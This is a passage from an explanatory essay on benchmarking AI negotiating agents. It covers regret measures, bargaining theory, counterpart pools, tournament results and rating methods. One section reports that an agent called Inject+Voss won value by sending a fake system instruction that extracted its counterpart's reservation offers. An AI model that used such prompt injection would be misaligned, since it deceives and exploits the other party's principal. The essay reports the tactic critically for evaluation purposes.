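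Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap to the reference, while giving it the true values took it past the reference. It could beat this "optimal" policy because only Claude was given the buyer's limit. The 1% result is more informative, because with the correct probabilities Claude had nearly all the information the reference had and still earned much less. Its developer should therefore work on how it chooses a price when the buyer's limit is uncertain, rather than on how well it estimates the limit.

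## Defining the best result when the counterpart is unpredictable

Zhang and colleagues wrote their counterpart's behaviour themselves, but an evaluator of real sales doesn't know how a buyer would have answered an offer the delegate never made, and may not know what range of buyers to expect. She can still define the best achievable result, but she has to state the assumptions it depends on.

### Four conditions

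Write C for the permitted conduct, P for the protocol, I for the information the delegate has or could reasonably get, and D for a probability distribution over counterparts. Then

best achievable result = max over s in S(C, P, I) of E[u(s, c)], with c drawn from D.

S(C, P, I) is the set of strategies that obey the rules of conduct and the protocol and rely only on the available information. A counterpart c consists of a private limit and a way of responding to offers, and u is the principal's surplus. If the evaluator leaves one condition open, the machine sale has several optima:

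| Condition left open | Highest average surplus |
|---|---|
| Conduct | $750 without bluffing, $1,000 with it, $1,563 with an invented overhaul |
| Protocol | $1,000 with one price, $1,333 with two |
| Information | $1,000 from the range alone, $1,250 with a hint, $2,000 with the buyer's exact limit |
| Distribution | $1,000 if limits run up to $10,000, $500 if they stop at $8,000 |

(The conduct figures come from the version in which the buyer asks for the owner's lowest price and then makes a final offer.)

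A delegate that averages $900 could score anywhere from 45% to 180%, depending on which of these figures the evaluator divides by. To define the best result, she needs rules of conduct, or the benchmark will be whatever the best liar could get. She also needs a protocol, which makes the set of strategies to search definite, and a fixed stock of information, which keeps hindsight out of the benchmark. She can settle these three conditions by reading the delegate's instructions or making a decision, but the distribution of counterparts is a fact about other people, and she may have little evidence of it.

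### Two possible ranges of buyers

Suppose the delegate may name one price, and the evaluator can't tell whether buyers' limits are spread evenly from $6,000 to $10,000 or only from $6,000 to $8,000. The best price is $8,000 for the wide range and $7,000 for the narrow one. A delegate that asks $8,000 earns nothing if the narrow range is correct, because no buyer would pay more than $8,000.

One way to choose a price is to minimise the largest regret, measured here against the best single price for each range. For a price p between $7,000 and $8,000, the regrets are

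wide range: 1,000 − (p − 6,000)(10,000 − p)/4,000 = (8,000 − p)²/4,000

narrow range: 500 − (p − 6,000)(8,000 − p)/2,000 = (p − 7,000)²/2,000.

As the price p rises from $7,000 to $8,000, the regret for the wide range falls and the regret for the narrow range grows. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal. Setting them equal and taking square roots gives 8,000 − p = √2 × (p − 7,000), so p is about $7,414 and the regret is about $86 for both ranges.

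The alternative is to give each range a probability and maximise the average. If the two are equally likely, the best price is $7,333.

| Price | Surplus, wide range | Surplus, narrow range | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $750 | $500 | $250 |
| $7,333 | $889 | $444 | $111 |
| $7,414 | $914 | $414 | $86 |
| $8,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $500 |

With equal odds, a price of $7,414 averages only about $3 a sale less than $7,333, so preparing for the worst costs little. It costs more when the odds are lopsided. If the wide range has only a 10% chance, $7,414 averages $464, compared with $526 for the best price, $7,053. Somebody who maximises the average would choose $7,414 only if she gave the wide range a 59% chance. An evaluator with records of similar buyers should therefore use them to estimate the odds, and keep minimax regret for cases where she has no evidence about the odds.

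"The worst" can mean either the lowest surplus or the lowest share of the optimum. A delegate that maximizes its guaranteed surplus would ask $7,000, which earns at least $500 in both cases. One that maximizes its guaranteed share of the optimum would ask $7,333, which earns 89% of the optimum in both.

The disagreement gets much larger when the seller knows less. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, works out the three rules for a seller who knows only the lowest and highest amounts a buyer might pay. Suppose the owner also has an old press with no scrap value, and a buyer would pay something between $1,000 and $10,000 for it. Hartline's formulas then give these guarantees:

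| Aim | Price | Lowest average revenue | Lowest share of the optimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guaranteed revenue | $1,000 | $1,000 | 10% | $9,000 |
| Highest guaranteed share | Random, from $1,000 to $10,000 | $303 | 30% | $6,972 |
| Smallest largest regret | Random, from $3,679 to $10,000 | $0 | 0% | $3,679 |

Two of the rules pick the price at random because any fixed price above $1,000 would not sell to a buyer whose limit is just below it. The rule that guarantees revenue sets the price at the least any buyer would pay, which *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) calls a trivial solution. Some buyers of the machine would pay no more than the dealer, so that rule would guarantee the owner nothing.

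Hartline favours the guaranteed share when deals come in very different sizes, because the largest deals dominate regret in dollars and the smallest dominate guaranteed revenue. That suits an evaluator comparing a delegate's work on lamps with its work on houses. An owner who wants as much money as possible from all her sales should care more about the houses, so regret in dollars is more informative for her. A share also depends on the baseline it is measured from. A sale at $7,000 when $8,000 was possible brings in 87.5% of the best possible price but only half the surplus. Hartline measures from the status quo, which for the machine is the dealer's offer.

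### When the buyer reacts

An evaluator with a transcript might look for the best strategy by keeping the counterpart's recorded behaviour fixed and changing the delegate's. This works for sealed bids or a shop with fixed prices, but it gives misleading results when the counterpart was responding to the delegate.

Suppose the owner's firm sells one machine a week to the same customer for ten weeks, and the dealer would buy any unsold machine for $6,000. The customer will pay up to $9,000 unless the firm asked more than $8,000 the week before. In that case, he gets a rival quote and will pay at most $7,000. One delegate asks $8,000 every week and another asks $9,000.

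| Price asked every week | Surplus earned | Best fixed price in a replay | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $20,000 | $9,000, earning $30,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $9,000 | $3,000 | $7,000, earning $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |

The customer was willing to pay the first delegate $9,000 every week only because it kept asking $8,000. A replay of the sales doesn't account for this, so the delegate seems to have given up $10,000. The second delegate annoyed the customer in the first week and sold nothing afterwards, yet its ordinary regret is smaller because by then no price would have earned much from him.

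Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this flaw and proposed policy regret instead. Let x₁, x₂, … be the delegate's actions and y₁, y₂, … an alternative sequence. Written for surplus rather than losses, the two definitions are

ordinary regret = max over y of Σ [u(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ) − u(x₁, …, xₜ)]

policy regret = max over y of Σ [u(y₁, …, yₜ) − u(x₁, …, xₜ)].

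Ordinary regret is calculated as if the delegate could switch to yₜ while the customer kept reacting to x. Policy regret is calculated as if the customer had been reacting to y from the start. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts.

The evaluator still has to decide which alternatives to allow. No fixed price beats $8,000 in the example, but a delegate that asked $8,000 for nine weeks and $9,000 in the tenth would earn $21,000, because the customer would have no later week to retaliate. The first delegate's policy regret is therefore $1,000 when measured against the best changing sequence of prices.

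*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising ordinary regret can undermine cooperation. In its version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up betraying each other and get 0.2 a round. Two who play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, get 0.6 a round. But their ordinary regret is high, because each seems to have passed up an easy gain every time the other cooperated.

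Policy regret is a better definition, but no strategy can guarantee low policy regret. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent whose behavior depends entirely on the player's first move. Suppose a customer will never buy again if the first price he hears is $8,500, and nobody could have known this. A delegate that happens to open at $8,500 can't recover, and its policy regret grows every week. An evaluator can use policy regret to measure how much the opening lost, but she should blame the delegate only if another opening would have done better on average across the customers it might have met.

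More is possible when the opponent has a limited memory. Arora and colleagues' method repeats one action for a block of rounds, so that the effects of earlier actions wear off, and treats the block's average result as a single observation. The firm could try each price for several weeks, since its customer remembers only the previous week. If customers held grudges for years, the firm would do better to try different prices on different customers.

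Within a single negotiation, the evaluator has to let the counterpart respond afresh from the first point where the new strategy differs from the old one. She can do that with a simulated buyer or an actor. If she has only a transcript of a sale to a stranger, she can't tell whether the stranger would have raised his third offer if the delegate hadn't lowered its second offer.

### When theory allows many outcomes

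If there is no buyer to rerun, game theory might supply his responses. This works neatly when nothing is secret. In Rubinstein (1982), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. If d₁ is the first proposer's patience and d₂ the other player's, the only perfect equilibrium gives the first proposer a share of

(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

Suppose everybody knows that the buyer's limit is $9,600, so the surplus is $3,600. If both sides have a patience of 0.9 and the owner makes the first offer, she gets 52.6% of the surplus, for a price of about $7,895. If the buyer's patience is only 0.4, she gets 93.75%, for a price of $9,375.

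Even when a model gives a unique answer, a small change in costs can change that answer greatly. Rubinstein also considers players who pay a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting. If a round costs the owner $10 and the buyer $11, the owner gets the whole $3,600 when she proposes first. If her cost is $12 and the buyer's is still $11, she gets only $11.

Patience is also partly the principal's choice when a delegate does the bargaining. In Liang and Xu's study, both sides' prompts gave a patience figure for each side, and these figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. The figure in the prompt need not match what delay really costs the principal. An evaluator should calculate the best result from the principal's real costs of delay and, if the principal may choose what its delegate announces, treat that choice as part of the strategy.

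Some benchmarks apply Rubinstein's result outside the conditions he assumed. Albayaydh and Zhao cite it as the theoretical basis for their bargaining task, even though each agent has a private valuation. Their efficiency score is still sound because it requires only the largest possible total surplus. But they can't use Rubinstein's formula to calculate how much of that total either agent should have won.

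When the buyer's limit is secret, theory may allow almost any division of the surplus. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, studied a seller who makes all the offers and can keep making them indefinitely. They proved that as the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the seller's average surplus in equilibrium can be any amount between nothing and what the best single price would earn. For the machine, that range is $0 to $1,000.

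At the low end, the buyer expects the price to fall soon and refuses to pay much now, so the seller has to cut the price. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, calculate one such equilibrium for weekly offers and an interest rate of 10% a year. Scaled to the machine, their result has the seller opening at only $6,168 and gaining about $84 on average. With daily offers, she opens at about $6,065.

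At the high end, she opens near $8,000 and lowers the price very slowly. If she ever cut it faster, the buyer would conclude that she was weak and wait for a price near $6,000. Fear of this keeps her from cutting faster, and she averages almost $1,000. In both equilibria, each side acts sensibly given what it expects of the other, and the theory doesn't determine which expectations people will have.

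When buyers also make offers, secret limits are another source of multiple equilibria. If a buyer unexpectedly offers $7,500, the seller may decide that the buyer is desperate and hold out for more. Bayes' rule can't exclude this belief, because it doesn't apply to a move that had zero probability. The risk of being misread can therefore keep buyers to many different patterns of offers. Even when each side's own value almost reveals the other's, *Alternating-offer bargaining* (2018) finds a variety of possible outcomes.

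Theorists can narrow the outcomes by adding assumptions, but the answer may then depend heavily on small details. If everybody knows that the buyer would pay at least $6,500, and only the seller makes offers, Ausubel and colleagues' results generally leave one outcome. With very frequent offers, the seller opens close to $6,500. Raising the bottom of the range by $500 thus replaces a spread of possible surpluses with a single surplus of about $500.

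This is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to predict the buyer from theory, but a smaller one for defining the best achievable result, because the maximum has a single value once she specifies how buyers respond to every offer. She can treat buyers who wait for price cuts and buyers who believe the price is firm as two cases, as with the two ranges of limits, and look for a strategy that does reasonably well against both.

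### Separate ceilings for the buyer and the seller

Even with every condition specified, the two sides may not both be able to reach their ceilings. In the wide-range case, the seller's ceiling is $1,000 if she names the only price, and the buyer's is $2,000 if he names it and knows about the dealer. These add up to $3,000, but the average surplus is only $2,000. With hindsight, the ceilings conflict even more. In the sale to the buyer who would have paid $9,600, each side's ceiling is the whole $3,600 surplus.

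Hartline presents a short proof of why this happens, credited to the economist Ilya Segal. A side that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets, on average, at least as much as it would under any other procedure. That average is its ceiling, so the two sides' ceilings must add up to at least the total that the best possible procedure could produce. If a coin toss decides who makes the offer, each side gets its ceiling half the time, so together they get at least half of that total on average.

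Suppose both limits are secret and spread evenly between $6,000 and $10,000. Each side's ceiling then averages about $333, and the two add up to about $667. Because the limits are secret, no unsubsidised procedure can create more than about $563 on average. If two companies each promised their customers 90% of these ceilings, the promises would total about $600, so at least one company would fall short if their delegates dealt only with each other.

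Both could keep the promise against weaker counterparts. A ceiling of this kind is the most one side could gain while the other side's behaviour stays fixed, so an evaluator shouldn't add two of them together or expect everyone in a market to reach theirs. To judge the pair, she should use the largest total surplus that the procedure and the two sides' private information allow.

### Whether to report a ceiling at all

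The evaluator invented the buyers, so a delegate that asks $7,000 scores 75% or 100% depending on the range she chose. A sceptic could conclude that the ceiling is meaningless. This objection is convincing for a one-off negotiation, such as the sale of a family company to its founder's estranged brother, because there is no data on comparable buyers and a precise score such as 82% would rest on a guess.

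But some conclusions hold whichever range is right. A delegate that asks $6,500 averages $438 with the wide range and $375 with the narrow one, while $7,000 would have earned $750 and $500. Any price below $7,000 does worse than $7,000 with both ranges. Any price above $8,000 earns nothing with the narrow range and, with the wide one, earns less than a price of $8,000 would. Each price between $7,000 and $8,000 is the best choice for some odds of the two ranges. The evaluator can therefore call $6,500 a mistake without knowing the odds, but she would need to know them to fault $7,600.

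Zhang and colleagues argue that the best achievable result depends on the counterpart but is still a usable ceiling. They object to benchmarks in which language models bargain only with each other, because the results reflect both the delegate's skill and the counterpart's unexplained behaviour. With a scripted counterpart, every delegate faces the same problem, and a developer can trace a shortfall to something the delegate did. For that purpose, it matters little whether real buyers behave the same way.

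Which range is right matters to a customer choosing between delegates. A delegate that asks $8,000 does better than one that asks $7,000 if the wide range is right, and worse if the narrow one is. The $8,000 delegate is the better choice only if the wide range has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. A score from a single simulator, however precise, can't show which delegate to choose unless the simulator resembles the customer's buyers.

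Reporting a range of scores makes that dependence visible:

| Price asked | Share of the optimum, wide range | Share of the optimum, narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 75% | 100% |
| $7,414 | 91% | 83% |
| $8,000 | 100% | 0% |

The range is useful only if the cases are well chosen. If the evaluator adds buyers with limits between $6,000 and $7,000, all three prices score zero in that case. A vendor could also leave out the narrow range and advertise 100% for a delegate that asks $8,000. The evaluator should choose the cases before she sees any scores and give her evidence for each. If past buyers show that one case is much more likely than the others, she should also report the average.

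She should also report the scores case by case, because two delegates' score ranges can overlap even when one delegate is better in every case. Suppose one delegate scores 60% with the wide range and 80% with the narrow one, and another scores 65% and 85%. The second delegate is better in both cases, so a customer can choose it without knowing which buyers she will meet.

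## Choosing the counterparts

An evaluator who tests delegates against many counterparts usually reports an average. That average depends on the counterpart pool, meaning which counterparts she includes and how often each appears. Two delegates can swap ranks when the pool changes, even though neither bargains differently.

Suppose some counterparts are conceders, who give way under pressure, and the rest are stonewallers, who don't. A hard bargainer earns its principal 90 points against a conceder but only 10 against a stonewaller, because most of those talks collapse. A flexible delegate earns 60 and 45. If q is the share of conceders in the pool, the averages are

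hard: 90q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 80q

flexible: 60q + 45(1 − q) = 45 + 15q.

The hard bargainer ranks first only if conceders make up more than about 54% of the pool (65q > 35).

| Conceders in the pool | Hard bargainer | Flexible delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 52.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 54 |
| 80% | 74 | 57 |

A vendor can improve its delegate's ranking by influencing the mix of counterparts. In a pool of five conceders and five stonewallers, the flexible delegate outscores the hard bargainer by 52.5 to 50. If the hard bargainer's developer persuades the evaluator to add two more conceders, the hard bargainer wins by 56.7 to 53.8.

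In a tournament the delegates are one another's counterparts, so every entrant changes the test for all the others.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As he explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and the program with the most points won. Tit for tat won both the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 62.

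Axelrod worked out that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two betrayals in a row, would have won the first tournament if someone had entered it. When someone entered it in the second, it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its tolerance of single betrayals.

He therefore checked whether tit for tat had also depended on a favorable pool of entrants. He recalculated the second tournament six times, each time giving one group of entrants five times its original weight. Tit for tat came first in five of these tournaments and second in the other. He also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones died out. A program called Harrington, which had come eighth by exploiting weak entrants, spread at first but declined once those entrants had disappeared. A delegate that profits from naive counterparts could also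 do worse if those counterparts switch to better software.

Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it never betrays first. It won overall because it did fairly well with almost everybody. An evaluator who counted only how often a delegate outscored its counterpart would have recorded no wins for it.

Entrants can also fill the pool with counterparts that favour them. For an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 programs. The team's programs recognised one another by their opening moves, and some then sacrificed their own scores to help the others. The team took the top three places. A company that enters a dozen versions of its delegate in a negotiation tournament could do the same, or get some of the benefit without intending to.

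### Programs that bargain over several issues

Since 2010 researchers have run a similar contest for bargaining software, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. In its early editions, two programs took turns proposing complete packages of terms and had three minutes to agree. Each program had its own side's value for every package but not the other side's. If they ran out of time, neither got anything. The organisers ranked the programs by their average result across opponents and scenarios.

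Entrants don't know which opponents their programs will face, so they can't tune for particular ones. But research groups and students wrote all of those opponents to win a competition, and a purchasing manager may bargain quite differently.

*Evaluating Practical Negotiating Agents* (Baarslag et al., 2013) analysed the 2011 competition, which attracted 18 teams from seven institutions. The winner, HardHeaded, conceded little until time had almost run out. The programs that adapted most to their opponents did reasonably well against many kinds of opponent but didn't necessarily win.

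The study also asked which strategies would survive if teams could switch. To see how such an analysis works, suppose five teams each enter a hard or a flexible program, and every program plays the other four. The payoffs (which differ from those in the first example) are:

| | Against a hard program | Against a flexible program |
|---|---|---|
| Hard program earns | 10 | 70 |
| Flexible program earns | 30 | 50 |

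If all five teams use flexible programs, each averages 50, but a team that switches to a hard program averages 70. A second team can then raise its average from 45 to 55 by switching too. A third would average 40 whether it switched or not, so the switching stops at two hard programs and three flexible ones. If all five teams start with hard programs, they switch to flexible ones until three hard programs remain. Both mixtures are stable, meaning no team gains by changing its program.

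A stable mixture's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here, each stable mixture attracts three of the six possible starting points. Baarslag and colleagues argue that a strategy's success should be judged by the size of the basin as well as by the strategy's score. A strategy that survives from many starting points is a safer choice for a developer who doesn't know what her competitors will release.

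Including self-play, in which each program also meets a copy of itself, can change a tournament's ranking. In the same five-program example, the three hard programs average 40 and the two flexible ones 35 without self-play. With self-play, the hard programs drop to 34 and the flexible ones rise to 38. Programs score poorly against hard opponents, and without self-play each hard program faces only two of them, while each flexible program faces three.

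Self-play is the fairer design for comparing entrants because it gives them all the same pool. It is also realistic for a popular product, whose customers will often face the same product in a negotiation. A delegate's performance against a copy of itself matters less to a firm whose suppliers all negotiate by telephone.

The competition's task has changed since 2011, so its champions are hard to compare across years. In the main negotiation league in 2024, programs were given the other side's preferences but not its reservation value. In 2025, one program made a series of deals with several others, and each deal's value to that program depended on its other deals.

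### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, modeled a competition between AI delegates on Axelrod's tournaments. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then had the agents bargain with each other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so only the instructions differed. The original paper describes about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in *PNAS* in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

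The researchers had a language model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents closed more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they also earned more points overall. In completed deals alone, however, warm agents earned less than the others and dominant agents earned more. Warmth helped because it kept talks from failing. An agent told to win with "ruthless tactics" did badly because its counterparts kept walking away.

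The evaluator partly determines how often counterparts walk away. The organisers explicitly told every agent that it could leave, which probably made ruthlessness more damaging to an agent's results. A seller's rude delegate is less likely to drive away a buyer who needs a machine by Friday and has found only one for sale.

In the book exchange that Anthropic ran, by contrast, the ruthless agents did slightly better than the cooperative ones, some of which gave ground on purpose, according to 凤凰网. Counterparts like these reward a tough delegate, whereas counterparts that leave punish it. (The tasks differed too, so the pool may not explain the whole contrast.)

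Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition, relied on prompt injection. According to MIT Sloan, it sent what looked like a system instruction, asking the counterpart to list three offers, from its opening one to its best and final one, and promising that the sender would not see the answers. Whenever the counterpart later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss used a line from its namesake, the negotiation author Chris Voss, and asked, "How am I supposed to do that?"

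This worked because the counterparts were gullible. A person would probably find the message bizarre, and a model with better defences would ignore it. Inject+Voss's score therefore reflects GPT-4o-mini's weakness more than how well the same instructions would do against other counterparts. Evaluators should forbid delegates from using prompt injection but still include some counterparts that attempt it, because a delegate's real counterparts may not follow the evaluator's rules.

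The competition's ranking also counted how satisfied the other side was, and Inject+Voss didn't win because it was in the bottom 4% on that measure. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, limits and strategy before each negotiation and guarded its plans against extraction. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it reached a deal 81% of the time and claimed more value than about 93% of its competitors.

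To check whether luck would decide the winner, the researchers simulated the competition 1,000 times at each of several sizes. They found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough for the same agent to win at least 95% of the time. More negotiations against the same agents make that ranking more reliable, but they can't show which agent would win against people, so the researchers began a separate test in which 259 people negotiated with the agents. At the time of the original paper, they had 1,550 of these negotiations, fewer than ten per agent, and estimated that they needed at least 100 per agent for a reliable ranking.

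### Five models at Yale

In December 2026, Newsroom America reported the Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations without naming the five models. The figures match those of a tournament that *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) described in April. The tournament used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3, all now well behind the best available models.

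Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 listings of second-hand and retail goods. In 400 of the listings, a deal could benefit both sides. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to agree. The table shows the approximate share of the surplus that each buyer won in those 400 listings, counting failed talks as zero.

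| Buyer | From o3 | From Gemini 2.5 Pro | From GPT-4.1 | From Gemini 2.5 Flash | From DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32% | 33% | 55% | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 35% | 49% | 48% | 55% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 23% | 40% | 36% | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 22% | 37% | 39% | 43% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 14% | 23% | 27% | 30% | 21% |

The seller affects the result about as much as the buyer does. GPT-4.1 wins 43% when it buys from DeepSeek-V3, while o3, a much better buyer, wins only 32% when it buys from a copy of itself. If one benchmark tested GPT-4.1 against an easy seller and another tested o3 against a hard one, a customer comparing the two scores would choose the wrong model.

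Even first place depends on the mix of sellers. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a slightly better buyer than o3 when the seller is also Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that model made up more than about 65% of sellers, and the rest were evenly divided among the other four, it would replace o3 at the top. GPT-4.1 would overtake DeepSeek-V3 if more than about 46% of sellers used Gemini 2.5 Flash. These reversals depend on gaps of two or three points, and each figure is based on 400 negotiations, so luck may explain some of them. The gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is far too large to be luck, and o3 does better than Flash against every seller.

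Self-play also makes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash look practically tied as sellers, with 57.7% and 57.6% of the surplus in completed deals. Without self-play, GPT-4.1 would have about 57% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 54.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer in the tournament, and without self-play it would be the only seller that never faced the weakest buyer.

The remaining 200 listings had no price that suited both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 as the seller still agreed to a losing deal in 11.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while copies of o3 never did. An evaluator who tested o3 only against itself would have missed the extra money it can make for a buyer and the harm it can do to a seller with a weak delegate.

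As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It still completed 95.6% of the possible deals, more than any other seller. This need not contradict the finding that ruthless agents drive counterparts away, because o3 also conceded a larger share of its remaining margin per round than any other seller. A delegate that opened just as high and refused to lower its price might have lost many of those deals.

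### Reducing a tournament to one skill number

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate each model's skill from the conditions it happened to face in PieArena. If model i negotiates with model j in scenario s, their formula predicts that model i's average share of the surplus will be

share = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η = θᵢ − θⱼ + γx + φₛ.

Here θ is a model's skill, γ is the effect of speaking first, and x is 1 if model i speaks first and −1 if it speaks second. The last term, φₛ, is the advantage of model i's role in that scenario. In the formula, model i always has the role that comes first in the researchers' data, so φₛ is negative if that role is the weaker one. A computer then finds the values of θ, γ and φₛ that best fit all the negotiations together.

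For models without the planning software, the estimate of γ is −0.109, so if two models have equal skill and equally strong roles, the one that speaks first would get about 47% of the surplus on average. In the home-repair scenario φₛ is 0.470, so the role matters much more than the speaking order.

Suppose one model's skill is 0.4 higher than another's, and the more skilled model speaks first in the home-repair negotiation. The formula predicts that it will get 68% of the surplus in the stronger role and 46% in the weaker one. With equal roles and no speaking-order effect, it would get 60%. An evaluator who saw only the 46% might conclude that the better model was worse, but the formula corrects for role and speaking order.

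The formula also uses the size of each result. Many rating systems record only who won, so they treat a 51% share the same as a 95% share. When Zhu and colleagues tested the formula on negotiations they had left out of the calculation, its predicted shares were off by an average of 13.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo ratings also depend on the order in which the computer processes the matches, which has nothing to do with skill.

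However, the researchers left out individual negotiations rather than whole models, so this test doesn't show how well the ratings predict results against a new counterpart. The pool was also unusually competent. The researchers started with 326 models and kept only those that could, among other things, recognise when no deal was worth making and complete a job offer without breaking the rules, whereas some real counterparts can do neither.

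Skill ratings also change when the opponents improve. In negotiations over several issues, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 rose from 12th of 13 models to seventh after every model got the planning software. The software therefore helped ERNIE 4.5 more than it helped the models it overtook, but the new ranking doesn't measure how much a customer would gain if ERNIE 4.5 had the software and her suppliers didn't.

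A more basic limitation of the formula is that a single skill number can't represent a cycle. Suppose delegate A takes 60% of the surplus from B, B takes 60% from C, and C takes 60% from A. If the formula rates A above B and B above C, it must also rate A above C, so it wrongly predicts that A will beat C. The best it can do is give all three the same skill and predict an even split every time. A customer whose suppliers all use C would read that the three delegates are equally good, although B would get her 60% and A only 40%.

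The ranking then depends on which other delegates enter. If C's developer submits a second copy of C, A averages 46.7%, B averages 53.3%, and each C averages 50%. B comes first without having improved, because it now faces two opponents it can beat.

Such cycles may be rare among negotiating models. In the Yale tournament, averaging each pair's completed deals over both roles gives the order o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model took more than half the surplus against every model ranked below it, though DeepSeek-V3 barely beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five models are too few to show whether cycles are rare, but an evaluator can easily check her own results for them before publishing a single ranking.

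### Matching the pool to the market

A firm that wants a delegate to negotiate its purchases should base the test counterparts on its own suppliers. It could choose suppliers at random, study how they have bargained, and have actors or models imitate them. The test would then include conceders and stonewallers in roughly the proportions the firm will meet.

The number of different counterparts matters more than the number of negotiations. Suppose 60% of the suppliers are conceders, so the hard bargainer in the opening example is the better choice by 58 to 54. If the evaluator samples 20 suppliers, there is a 24% chance that ten or fewer will be conceders, which would lead her to choose the flexible delegate by mistake. With 200 suppliers, the chance of the wrong choice falls to about 4%. She would learn more about the original 20 by running 100 negotiations with each, but that wouldn't correct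 an unlucky sample.

Sampling counterparts is expensive, and the records may be confidential or too sparse to base imitations on. The sample also goes out of date. A firm that tests against human sales staff in January may find in June that half of them have handed negotiations to AI delegates. Suppliers can also adapt to the delegate, since those who lose money by conceding to it have a reason to stop.

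A public benchmark serves customers in many markets, so no single sample of counterparts will suit them all. It can report results by type of counterpart instead. From the four figures in the opening example, a customer who expects 70% conceders can work out that the hard bargainer would earn her 66 points and the flexible delegate 55.5. The evaluator has to define the types, which can be awkward because a supplier may give way on price but refuse to discuss delivery. She also needs enough negotiations with each type to make the separate figures reliable. If there are many types and few tests of each, some delegate will top a category by luck, and its vendor will advertise the result.

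### Hidden counterparts and worst cases

If developers know the counterparts in advance, they can train a delegate to exploit those counterparts' habits. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping some counterparts secret, but a lower score against the secret ones doesn't prove that the developer cheated.

Bergemann and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, first on examples of negotiations and then by having it bargain with GPT-4.1. As a buyer, the trained model won about 21% of the surplus from GPT-4.1 but only 12% from o3-mini, which it had not met in training. Before any of this training, it had won about 23% from GPT-4.1 and 12% from o3-mini, so the drop came from facing a tougher seller. Without testing the untrained model too, they could not have ruled out that the model had learned to beat only GPT-4.1.

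If the evaluator keeps the counterparts secret, outsiders can't judge whether they are realistic and have to trust her. Developers who repeatedly submit new versions can also learn about them from the scores alone, so she will have to replace the counterparts from time to time.

Another way to avoid choosing frequencies is to score each delegate by its worst result against any type. The hard bargainer then gets 10 and the flexible delegate 45, however common each type is. This suits a principal who could not survive a failed negotiation, such as a manufacturer with a single supplier for a vital part. It is too pessimistic for most principals, since it leaves out the hard bargainer's 90 points against conceders. The choice of which types to include still matters, because a counterpart who never agrees to anything would reduce every delegate's score to zero.

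### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed calculating the weights instead of choosing them. Their method, Nash averaging, treats the choice of a delegate as a game. Let aᵢⱼ be delegate i's average advantage over delegate j, so that aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ. The evaluator looks for weights pⱼ that are never negative, add up to 1, and satisfy

Σⱼ aᵢⱼpⱼ ≤ 0 for every delegate i.

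This means no delegate has an advantage over the weighted pool. If more than one set of weights satisfies the condition, she takes the most even one. Each delegate's score is then its weighted sum, so the best possible score is zero.

In the cycle of A, B and C, each delegate gets a weight of one third and all three tie. When C's developer submits a second copy, the two copies share C's third and the tie remains. Nobody can improve a delegate's rank by flooding the tournament with duplicates, which would have spoiled the Southampton team's plan at least in part. (Their programs were not all duplicates, since some existed to lose to the others.)

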